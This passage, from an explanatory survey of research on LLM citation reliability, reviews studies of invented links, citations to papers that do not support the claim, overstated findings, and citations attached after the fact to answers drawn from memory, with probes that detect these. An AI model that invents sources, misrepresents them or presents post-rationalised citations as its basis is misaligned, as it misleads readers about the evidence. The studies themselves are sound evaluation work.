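| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Overall, the deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links and the search models 4.8%. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' average mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every search model except the two Claude models, so the comparison doesn't show that deep research itself leads to more invented links.

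None of the four OpenAI search models had any stale links. Rao and colleagues think these models may have made up their broken links, because a system that retrieves real pages would sometimes return one that had since gone offline. However, a model can also produce a stale link without retrieving a page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that wrote the address of a government site from its training data after the site had shut down.

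The archive test can also wrongly count a real page as hallucinated if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same test, notes that no archive covers the whole web.

Links to scientific publishers are particularly hard to check because many publishers' sites block automated visitors and return a 403 ("forbidden") error. In a second set of links, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, between 6.6% and 17.0% returned this error, mostly from sites such as ScienceDirect and ResearchGate. Rao and colleagues left these links out of their counts of non-resolving links. When they opened a sample of 383 in a real browser, they classed 99.7% as not dead, but only 16% showed the page, and the rest still led to a paywall or a block. A site that blocks every automated request may do so even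 for an address that never existed, so the sample can't show that all of these pages were real.

A more recent check, in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), met fewer obstacles. A judge rechecked 6,852 citations that an earlier check had accepted as real, and couldn't determine whether 2.74% of them were. In about a quarter of those cases, it reported that a site had refused access. The problem was worse for medical citations, where the judge often ran into paywalls.

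The ten systems in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones produce far fewer broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found one failed link among 2,159 from GPT-5.4, compared with failure rates of 19.2% for Llama 4 Maverick and 16.1% for OSS-120B, both open-weight models. These figures count pages that blocked the checker as failures, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Rao and colleagues.

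A model can also check its own links. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that visits an address and reports whether it is live, stale, probably hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 questions and let the models replace bad links before finishing.

| Model | Non-resolving links without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
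| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates count only links that the tool confirmed as broken. It classed another 10% to 20% as unknown, mostly because of blocks and time limits. In a separate sample of unknown links, 11% were dead. If the same share applied here, the true rates would be one or two percentage points higher.

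The model also has to act on the results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still broken. A host could avoid this by removing flagged links itself instead of leaving the decision to the model.

For scientific papers, looking up the DOI in Crossref is usually a better test than visiting the publisher's site, because Crossref answers automated requests. The program should also compare the cited title with the title in the Crossref record. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the cardiovascular system, but the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. A link built from that PMID would work, so urlhealth would report it as live.

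## Real papers that do not support the claim

A working DOI or PMID can lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited PMID 34407296. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its text, but the PMID belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

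### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation. The details vary between studies. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) counts partial support towards precision but requires full support for recall.

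Suppose a model answers the question about brisk walking with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Papers cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk walking lowers systolic blood pressure by about 4 points | A and B | A does, but B tested cycling |
| The fall appears within 12 weeks | A and C | Both do |
| Walking is safe soon after a heart attack | D | No, D excluded people with heart disease |
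| Most people are still walking a year later | None | No citation |

Three of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 60%. Two of the four claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%. If the model deleted its citations of B and D, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 50%. A system can therefore look very accurate on precision alone by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

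### A citation audit in biomedicine

Jeong's benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved research questions, such as whether treatments that improve the brain's waste clearance could slow Alzheimer's disease. The questions have no agreed answers, so a model can't score well by repeating a known answer and its source. The models had ten tools for searching PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and databases of drugs, genes and proteins, and could use them for up to ten rounds per question.

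Jeong collected 4,863 citations from three open-weight models. Only about 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) led to no record. One of the models, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract of each real paper and judged whether the paper supported the claim it was cited for. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the judging. A "wrong paper" is one that gives the claim no support at all.

| Model that wrote the citations | Real citations | Wrong paper (GLM-5.1 as judge) | Wrong paper (Opus 4.7 as judge) | Partly supported (GLM-5.1) | Supported (GLM-5.1) |
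|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 49.9% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 37.4% |

DeepSeek-V4 wrote 72% of these citations, so the overall rates mostly reflect that model. Weighting the three models equally gives a rate of 30%. The headline figure also leaves out the many citations that only partly supported their claims. GLM-5.1 rated only 37.4% of the real citations as fully supporting their claims. When Jeong had 25 of the partly supporting citations judged again by a stricter standard, 10 failed.

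The 0.7% may understate how often models invented identifiers, because some of the wrong-paper citations may be invented PMIDs that happened to exist. PubMed numbers its records in sequence with few gaps, so a PMID that a model makes up or mistypes usually belongs to a real paper. Trial registration numbers have large gaps, and most of GLM-5.1's nonexistent identifiers were trial numbers.

Wrong papers also turned up in answers that otherwise looked well sourced. Across 879 answers, those with a wrong-paper citation were about as likely as the others to pass a separate check for real supporting evidence. Citations in model-written reference answers were far worse. Nearly all of the PMIDs existed, but about 74% of the roughly 360 sampled pointed to papers that didn't support the text.

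Two of the three models used their tools less often on harder questions. On 525 questions from lists of research priorities, GLM-5.1 made no tool call in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4 in 62%, compared with 21% and 31% on a broader set. Qwen3.6 stayed at about 20% on both. In many of the answers without tool calls, the model declined the question, and in the rest it wrote everything from memory, including any PMIDs.

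Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage on the 657 hardest questions. GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% of them with tools and 30.8% without. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. Chance would not usually produce a gap that large with this many questions, so the tools probably helped GPT-5.5 a little.

No medical expert has checked the judges' verdicts. A non-expert read 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed on, and marked 6 as wrong papers. GLM-5.1 had marked 18 of the same 50 as wrong, and Opus 4.7 had marked 11. Either the judges were too strict, or the reader accepted papers on the right topic that didn't establish the claim. Until experts check the verdicts, 15.9% is best treated as one model's estimate.

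### Whether more searching improves support

In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) tested how support for a model's claims changes with the evidence it receives. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning the direction of the atoms' magnetic moments and how that pattern repeats through the crystal. For each material, the model answered six times from memory, six times from the abstracts returned by a single search, and six times as an agent that searched four databases repeatedly and read open-access papers.

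The citation integrity score runs from 0 to 1. A cited paper earns full credit only if it exists, has not been retracted, does not come from a suspicious publisher, and has an abstract that supports the claim. If the model cites even one paper that is nonexistent, excluded or contradicts the claim, its score for that magnetic order is zero.

| Evidence | Citation integrity | Citations whose abstract contradicts the claim |
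|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.425 | 21 of 122 (17%) |
| One search | 0.812 | 65 of 1,274 (5%) |
| Full agent | 0.867 | 36 of 550 (7%) |

The single search brought most of the improvement. The further gain from the full agent could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.014 to 0.139) includes zero. The low score for citing from memory reflects both titles that led to no indexed paper and real papers that didn't support the claim.

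The judge compared every claim with the cited paper's abstract, even when the agent had read the full paper. So it could accept a claim that only the full text contradicts, or find no support for a correct detail that the abstract omits. The full agent described how the magnetic pattern repeats for 50% of its magnetic orders, compared with 15% for the single search. Abstracts often omit this detail, so the score may understate how well the full agent's citations support its claims.

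*Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models that researched questions on the web. It checked whether the links they cited worked. For each citation, a judging model also decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts it was cited for. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on the right topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
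| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links were almost perfect, but fewer than half of its citations passed the factual check. Newer versions weren't reliably better, as Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

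The study then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and most of the drop came by 30 calls. Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, at least 92% of the pages were on the right topic. The study attributes the decline to information overload.

The method may account for some of these failures. When a passage ends with a citation, the program that extracts claims applies that citation to all the uncited sentences before it. If models write longer passages after more searching, more sentences will fail because they are checked against a source that the model cited only for the last one.

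Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found a difference in the other direction. They put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025 and built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources GPT-5 judged to support it.

From these grids they calculated citation accuracy (the same as precision) and citation thoroughness, the share of all possible supporting citations that the answer included. In their example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources could have provided ten supporting citations, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

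| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

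The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The last column is also hard to reconcile with the first. Copilot's averages imply that each answer has about 11 citations, 7 of them accurate, but fewer than one relevant statement with any support. Most of its accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The accuracy figures are probably safer to use.

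GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than in web search mode. But the two modes are different products, and deep research gave 1.4 citations per statement, compared with 0.4 for web search. The experiment with tool limits changed less between its conditions, so it is better evidence about how the amount of searching affects accuracy. One search helps a great deal compared with none, but there is little evidence that extra searches make citations more accurate.

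### How models attach the wrong paper

A search returns many records at once, and the model has to match each finding to its own identifier as it writes. In Jeong's vaccine example, the model went wrong at this step. Venkit and colleagues found that search systems often cited an irrelevant source even when another source on the system's list supported the statement.

Models can confuse documents as well as identifiers. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three tools PDFs of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. In its review, Google's NotebookLM attributed a quote to one of the articles that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript and doesn't appear in the article itself.

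The same study shows that a model can overstate what a paper contributes even when it has the full text. Human reviewers had earlier classified 84 of the 102 articles as mentioning the plume only in passing. Claude Code classed 40% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and OpenAI's Codex 79%. Yet every quotation that Claude Code and Codex took from the articles was accurate word for word, so an accurate quotation doesn't show that a paper investigated the subject.

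Models also tend to exaggerate agreement. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked NotebookLM for areas of agreement in the literature, its answer included a claim of "absolute consensus", although the instructions prohibited describing anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citation sentences by human authors with GPT-5.1's versions of the same sentences. By majority vote of three human raters, the share that presented the cited work as support rose from 37% to 55%, and the share that contrasted with it fell from 26% to 18%. The sample was only 77 sentences, but both changes appeared in each rater's judgments.

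Small distortions of a source may be more common than citations of a completely wrong paper. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Keplinger and colleagues in which OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a dermatology review. About 95% of the review's references were identifiable, but more than half of its cited statements misrepresented the source in at least one subtle way.

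Models overstate some findings because they have read only the abstract. Suppose the abstract of the walking trial reports lower blood pressure, while the discussion says that people already on medication saw no benefit. A model with only the abstract could claim that walking lowers blood pressure in all older adults, and a judge with only the abstract would accept the claim. Jeong had 149 citations judged again using the full text, and 16.1% were to the wrong paper, almost the same as the rate from abstracts. This suggests that abstracts are enough to estimate how often a citation is to a completely wrong paper. It is weaker evidence about claims that are only too broad, because a judge would probably class those as partly supported.

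Another cause is secondary citation, which means citing a paper for a result it only reports from another source, as when an author cites a review for the findings of a trial. Servers that return passages make this easy. A passage from a paper's introduction may describe another team's result, but it carries the DOI of the paper in which the passage appears. If the model cites that DOI, the reader will find the claim there but not the data behind it.

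### How far to trust automatic judges

Almost all of these results depend on a language model to judge whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. How well the model's judgements match people's varies a lot between studies, and seems to depend on how much text the model has to search.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gave its judge a medical claim and the exact quotation meant to support it. Hwang and colleagues used excerpts from the sources, and Venkit and colleagues used whole web pages.

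| Study | What the judge read | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | One quotation | 91% and 89% with two annotators, on 70 pairs |
| Hwang and colleagues | Excerpts | 69% on whether a claim had full support, 75% on whether a citation supported its claim |
| Venkit and colleagues | A whole web page | Correlation of 0.62, on 100 pairs |

The studies used different judges, claims and measures, so the comparison is rough. In the first study, the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 and 0.81 between judge and annotator, and 0.85 between the annotators. *Verified Misguidance* reports similar values for its judge, from 0.79 to 0.88. Jeong's judges agreed much less with the non-expert reader (0.29 for GLM-5.1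 and 0.51 for Opus 4.7), partly because the sample contained many disputed cases.

Judges can be too lenient or too strict. In 85% of the disagreements over full support in Hwang and colleagues' study, the judge accepted a claim that a researcher rejected. But in all 14 disagreements over single quotations, the judge was stricter than the annotator. Sun and Peng's judge got 8 of 31 hard cases wrong, most often by accepting a specific magnetic pattern when the abstract described the pattern only in general terms.

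People also differ in how strictly they judge whether a source supports a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators, each of whom checked about 100 claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

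An imperfect judge can give a roughly correct rate of unsupported citations across thousands of them, even when its verdict on a single citation needs a human check. Suppose that 15% of citations are unsupported, and that a judge catches 80% of these but also rejects 5% of the supported ones. It will report a rate of about 16%, close to the true 15%. But about a quarter of the citations it rejects will be supported, and it will miss a fifth of the unsupported ones.

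### How often human authors misquote papers

Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 citations in medical publications against their sources.

| Type of error | Share of citations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
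| Major: the source doesn't support the claim at all | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |
| Minor: a detail is wrong | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% |
| Secondary citation | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% |

The rates for each type come from different sets of studies, so they don't add up to the total. In one minor error, a paper cited a study for "42 patients" when the study had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Quotation accuracy has not improved since researchers began to study it in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. The newer analysis reports a lower rate because it adjusts for studies that counted references instead of individual citations. With the same adjustment, the studies in the earlier analysis give 17.0%.

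Jeong's 15.9% counts only papers that give no support at all, so it is better compared with the human rate of 8.0% for major errors than with the human total of 16.9%. On that basis, the three models did somewhat worse than human authors, at 10.6% or 15.9% depending on the judge. The comparison is still loose, because the models were answering unsolved questions, for which direct evidence may be scarce, while the human citations came mostly from finished, peer-reviewed papers.

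## Citing a source that was not read or not used

A citation can be accurate and support its claim even if the model didn't take the claim from the paper, as in the brisk walking example. This can happen in three ways.

| What happened | What the model had | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| It never opened the source | A title or a search snippet | The log of tool calls shows no fetch |
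| It opened only the abstract | The authors' own summary | The log shows a request for the record but none for the full text |
| It had the whole paper, but the answer didn't depend on it | Everything | Only an experiment can tell, such as changing the paper and asking again |

"Read" is ambiguous when applied to a model. A model processes every token of a paper that enters its context window, but its answer may still come from what it learned in training. It is clearer to say that a model has read any text that reached it while it worked on the answer, and has used a source only if the answer would have been different without it.

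### Sources the model never opened

Research agents open few of the pages they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) collected reports on 65 research questions from two models with web search (GPT Luna 5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and counted how many of its cited pages each model had opened.

| | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
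| Documents cited | 496 | 1,458 |
| Documents opened | 95 (19%) | 34 (2%) |
| Reports for which the model opened no page | 45 of 65 | 44 of 65 |

Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. The researchers' 2% figure for Sonnet 5 counts only explicit fetches of a full page, so it may understate how much text the model received through its search results.

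The researchers then tested whether reading more would improve the reports. They measured smoothing, their term for making a claim stronger or broader than the cited documents as a whole justify. For each claim, one program collected supporting evidence from the documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the claim. A judging model compared the claim with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading.

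| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and an instruction to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| The full text of the documents it had cited | 23% | 51% |
| The full text and the instruction | 12% | 25% |

In one of the original reports, the model advised that a system learning new tasks should protect its old knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently, although the cited documents included evidence that freezing works. The version written from the full documents, with the instruction, presented both methods as options.

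These percentages depend on the judge, and a human annotator agreed with it on only 62% of the claims it flagged. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because the same judge scored all of them. For both models, the full text alone helped only modestly, so a logged fetch doesn't show that the model took account of what it fetched.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that 7% of citations by GPT-4o models were to pages that did not appear in the search log. Either the log was incomplete or the models cited these pages from memory.

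### Sources the model knew only from the abstract

Reading only abstracts doesn't always make the result worse. *Affinage*, the collection of model-written gene summaries, relies on abstracts, and its makers tested adding full papers for 100 genes. They could obtain only about 46% of the cited papers. For the 76 genes they could compare, adding full papers raised the number of findings the model extracted by 16.2%, from 925 to 1,075. But the first processing stage used about 15 times as many tokens, and a judging model rated the full-text summary better for 20 genes and the abstract-only summary better for 24, with 33 ties.

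The makers conclude that abstracts are the right default for their purpose. That seems reasonable for a short account of what a gene does, because authors put that kind of result in the abstract. The test provides weaker evidence about methods, side effects or limitations, and more than half of the papers were missing from the full-text version too. A model can honestly cite a paper for its main finding after reading only the abstract, as long as the reader knows this.

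### Correct and faithful citations

In the third case, the paper is in front of the model but has no influence on the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a correct citation, which supports its statement, and a faithful one. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives retrieved passages and answers from them. By their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

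1. The document is one of those that the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal influence on the statement.

Suppose a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model drew the answer from its training and cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation post-rationalised. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases. Careless word matching could also lead a model to cite the nightlife document, which would be both incorrect and post-rationalised.

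Some systems write the whole answer before searching for papers to cite, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense, even when all of them are correct.

The definition suggests two tests, both of which researchers have now tried. First, if someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, a model that relied on that document should change its statement or find other support for it. Second, if someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

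### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tried the second test by planting a few of the model's own words in a document that it had no reason to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later used this method in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages and asked it who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*.

1. **Answer.** The model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker, and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that says so.
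2. **Plant.** The researchers copied four words from that sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of passage 4. This passage summarises the plot of a Batman television episode and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. **Check.** They asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

The four words don't make the television episode a good source for the cast of a film. The model probably chose the new citation by matching words, since the answer stayed the same and its original source was still available.

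In the original study, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model designed to cite its sources, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. They inserted short statements, averaging two to four tokens, into documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures measure how often the model cited a document after it was altered, so they don't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

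They also lack a control. A model might cite the altered document even without the planted words, particularly if it had already cited that document elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. Without the planted words, it cited that passage for none of them, because the researchers planted words only in passages that the model hadn't cited for that claim, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. The attributable rate is therefore also 14.0%.

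The control makes a much larger difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If we count any citation of the altered passage, the model cited it in 58 of 69 cases (84%), but it cited the passage in all 69 cases in the control, so planting the words reduced the number of citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, planting the words led the model to cite the passage for 9 of the 69 claims.

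### Whether rewarding correct answers helps

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built by training the same Qwen model further with reinforcement learning. This training mainly rewarded answers that matched a reference. The table shows the attributable rates for passages that the models retrieved but did not cite.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
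|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The extra training brought no detectable improvement. R-Search did worse than the original model on all four datasets, although the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The study could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points. An agent earned the same reward whichever passage it cited, which probably explains the result. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the probe to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words.

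The agents normally decide what to search for, but in this test they received five fixed passages, and Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions. Training might affect citations differently when an agent does its own searching.

A model that cites the passage with the planted words may also be following its instructions, because that passage now contains part of the claim and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The probe can also miss unfaithful citations, since a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the best matching passage would ignore the planted words and pass. The 14.0% is therefore good evidence that word matching can decide a citation, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

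### Inside one model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), a study of a model's internal workings, also found that shallow matching affects citations. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B simple factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, each once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

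The decision to cite depended on many parts of the network. An early step matched the name in the question, Uganda, with the same name in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, Kampala, was not among the factors that most affected the decision. We would expect that state to matter more if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

The researchers could also adjust citations while leaving answers almost unchanged. When they strengthened the relevant components by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had left out. Weakening a similar set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. So answering and citing seem to be partly separate processes, at least in a small model with one-sentence documents. Larger models that read whole papers may work differently.

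A researcher who controls the documents can test whether a model's citation is faithful by changing a fact in them and checking whether the answer changes to match. Van Dort and Heuss argue that nobody can establish faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone, which is true when there is only one answer to examine.

### Changing a fact and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a method they call counterfactual value substitution. One of their questions was when the medieval Seljuk Empire began and ended.

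1. The model answers, and its answer contains a number that also appears in the retrieved passages. Here it is 1037, the year the empire began.
2. A program replaces 1037 with a false value, 1866, everywhere in the passages and their titles.
3. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.
4. If the new answer gives 1866, the number came from the passages. If it still gives 1037, the number came from memory, because 1037 is no longer in the text. If it gives neither, the case doesn't count.

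The model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2, but neither passage gave that date, so it came from the model's memory. In another case, the program changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages, and the model reported that date with citations. The date is absurd, but the citations correctly identify its source.

The researchers applied the method to 800 questions per model from ASQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. For Qwen2.5-7B, 426 cases gave a clear result, and in 35 of them (8.2%) the number came from memory.

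| Model | Parameters | Numbers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four larger Qwen and Llama models in the table, from 3 billion parameters up, attached citations to these claims about as often as to claims that came from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35.

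The rate depends on how far the program moves a date, as the researchers found when they varied the distance for two models.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason to reject an obviously wrong date, so the results for the larger changes partly reflect common sense. In the Seljuk example, an extreme case, the program moved the founding of a medieval empire by 829 years because it recognised only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplied other numbers by a factor. Few cases had this or similar faults, and removing them lowers the 7B model's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%. The smallest changes probably give the best estimate of how often these models ignore a plausible source.

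The rate also depends on other details of the method. In an earlier version, the program edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still find the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the date in the passages and the date it had learned in training, with a warning that the source looked wrong. For the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore*, it gave the planted year, 2029, with a note that this might be an error. The smaller models almost never answered this way. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than one that repeats or ignores the false date, because it separates the source's claim from the model's own answer.

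### Why support checks miss these citations

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment classifier, a standard check of support that estimates whether one text follows from another, could identify the claims from memory. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other classifiers did little better.

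The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where memory and source usually agree, but it doesn't explain this result. The program had removed the original number from every passage, so all 35 of the 7B model's claims from memory cited passages that lacked it, while 96.5% of the cited claims from passages had their number in the cited text. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The experiment therefore also shows that these classifiers are bad at noticing a changed number. The language-model judges used in most studies of citation support might do better.

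The best detectors compared how likely the model was to write the number when it had the passages and when it didn't. They averaged an AUROC of 0.79, but they weren't accurate enough to use. At most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory, so most of their warnings would have been false.

A model can know a fact without relying on that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. So even when a model could have answered without a paper, a reader can't assume that the answer came from memory.

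All of these rates come from open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and almost entirely from questions that Wikipedia can answer. Two other datasets gave rates of 4.5% and 2.4%, but these were based on only four and three claims from memory. The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, so the largest models might rely on memory more. Nobody has shown that the rise continues, though, and the 14B model's warnings suggest that larger models may handle conflicts differently. The substitution requires only control over the retrieved text, so researchers could also run it on the best commercial models with real papers.

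### Search agents that confirm what they already know

A model can also rely on memory to decide what to search for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu, examined this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

The researchers first took away all search tools, and MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. They then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%. The agents had abandoned answers they knew when the search didn't confirm them.

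This is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem, because a careful researcher would also hesitate to give an answer that no document supports, and an admission of failure scores the same as a wrong answer. In the Wikipedia test by Chandradevan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 made the opposite error, usually answering from memory after a search found nothing.

In more than half of each model's search queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agents visibly used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

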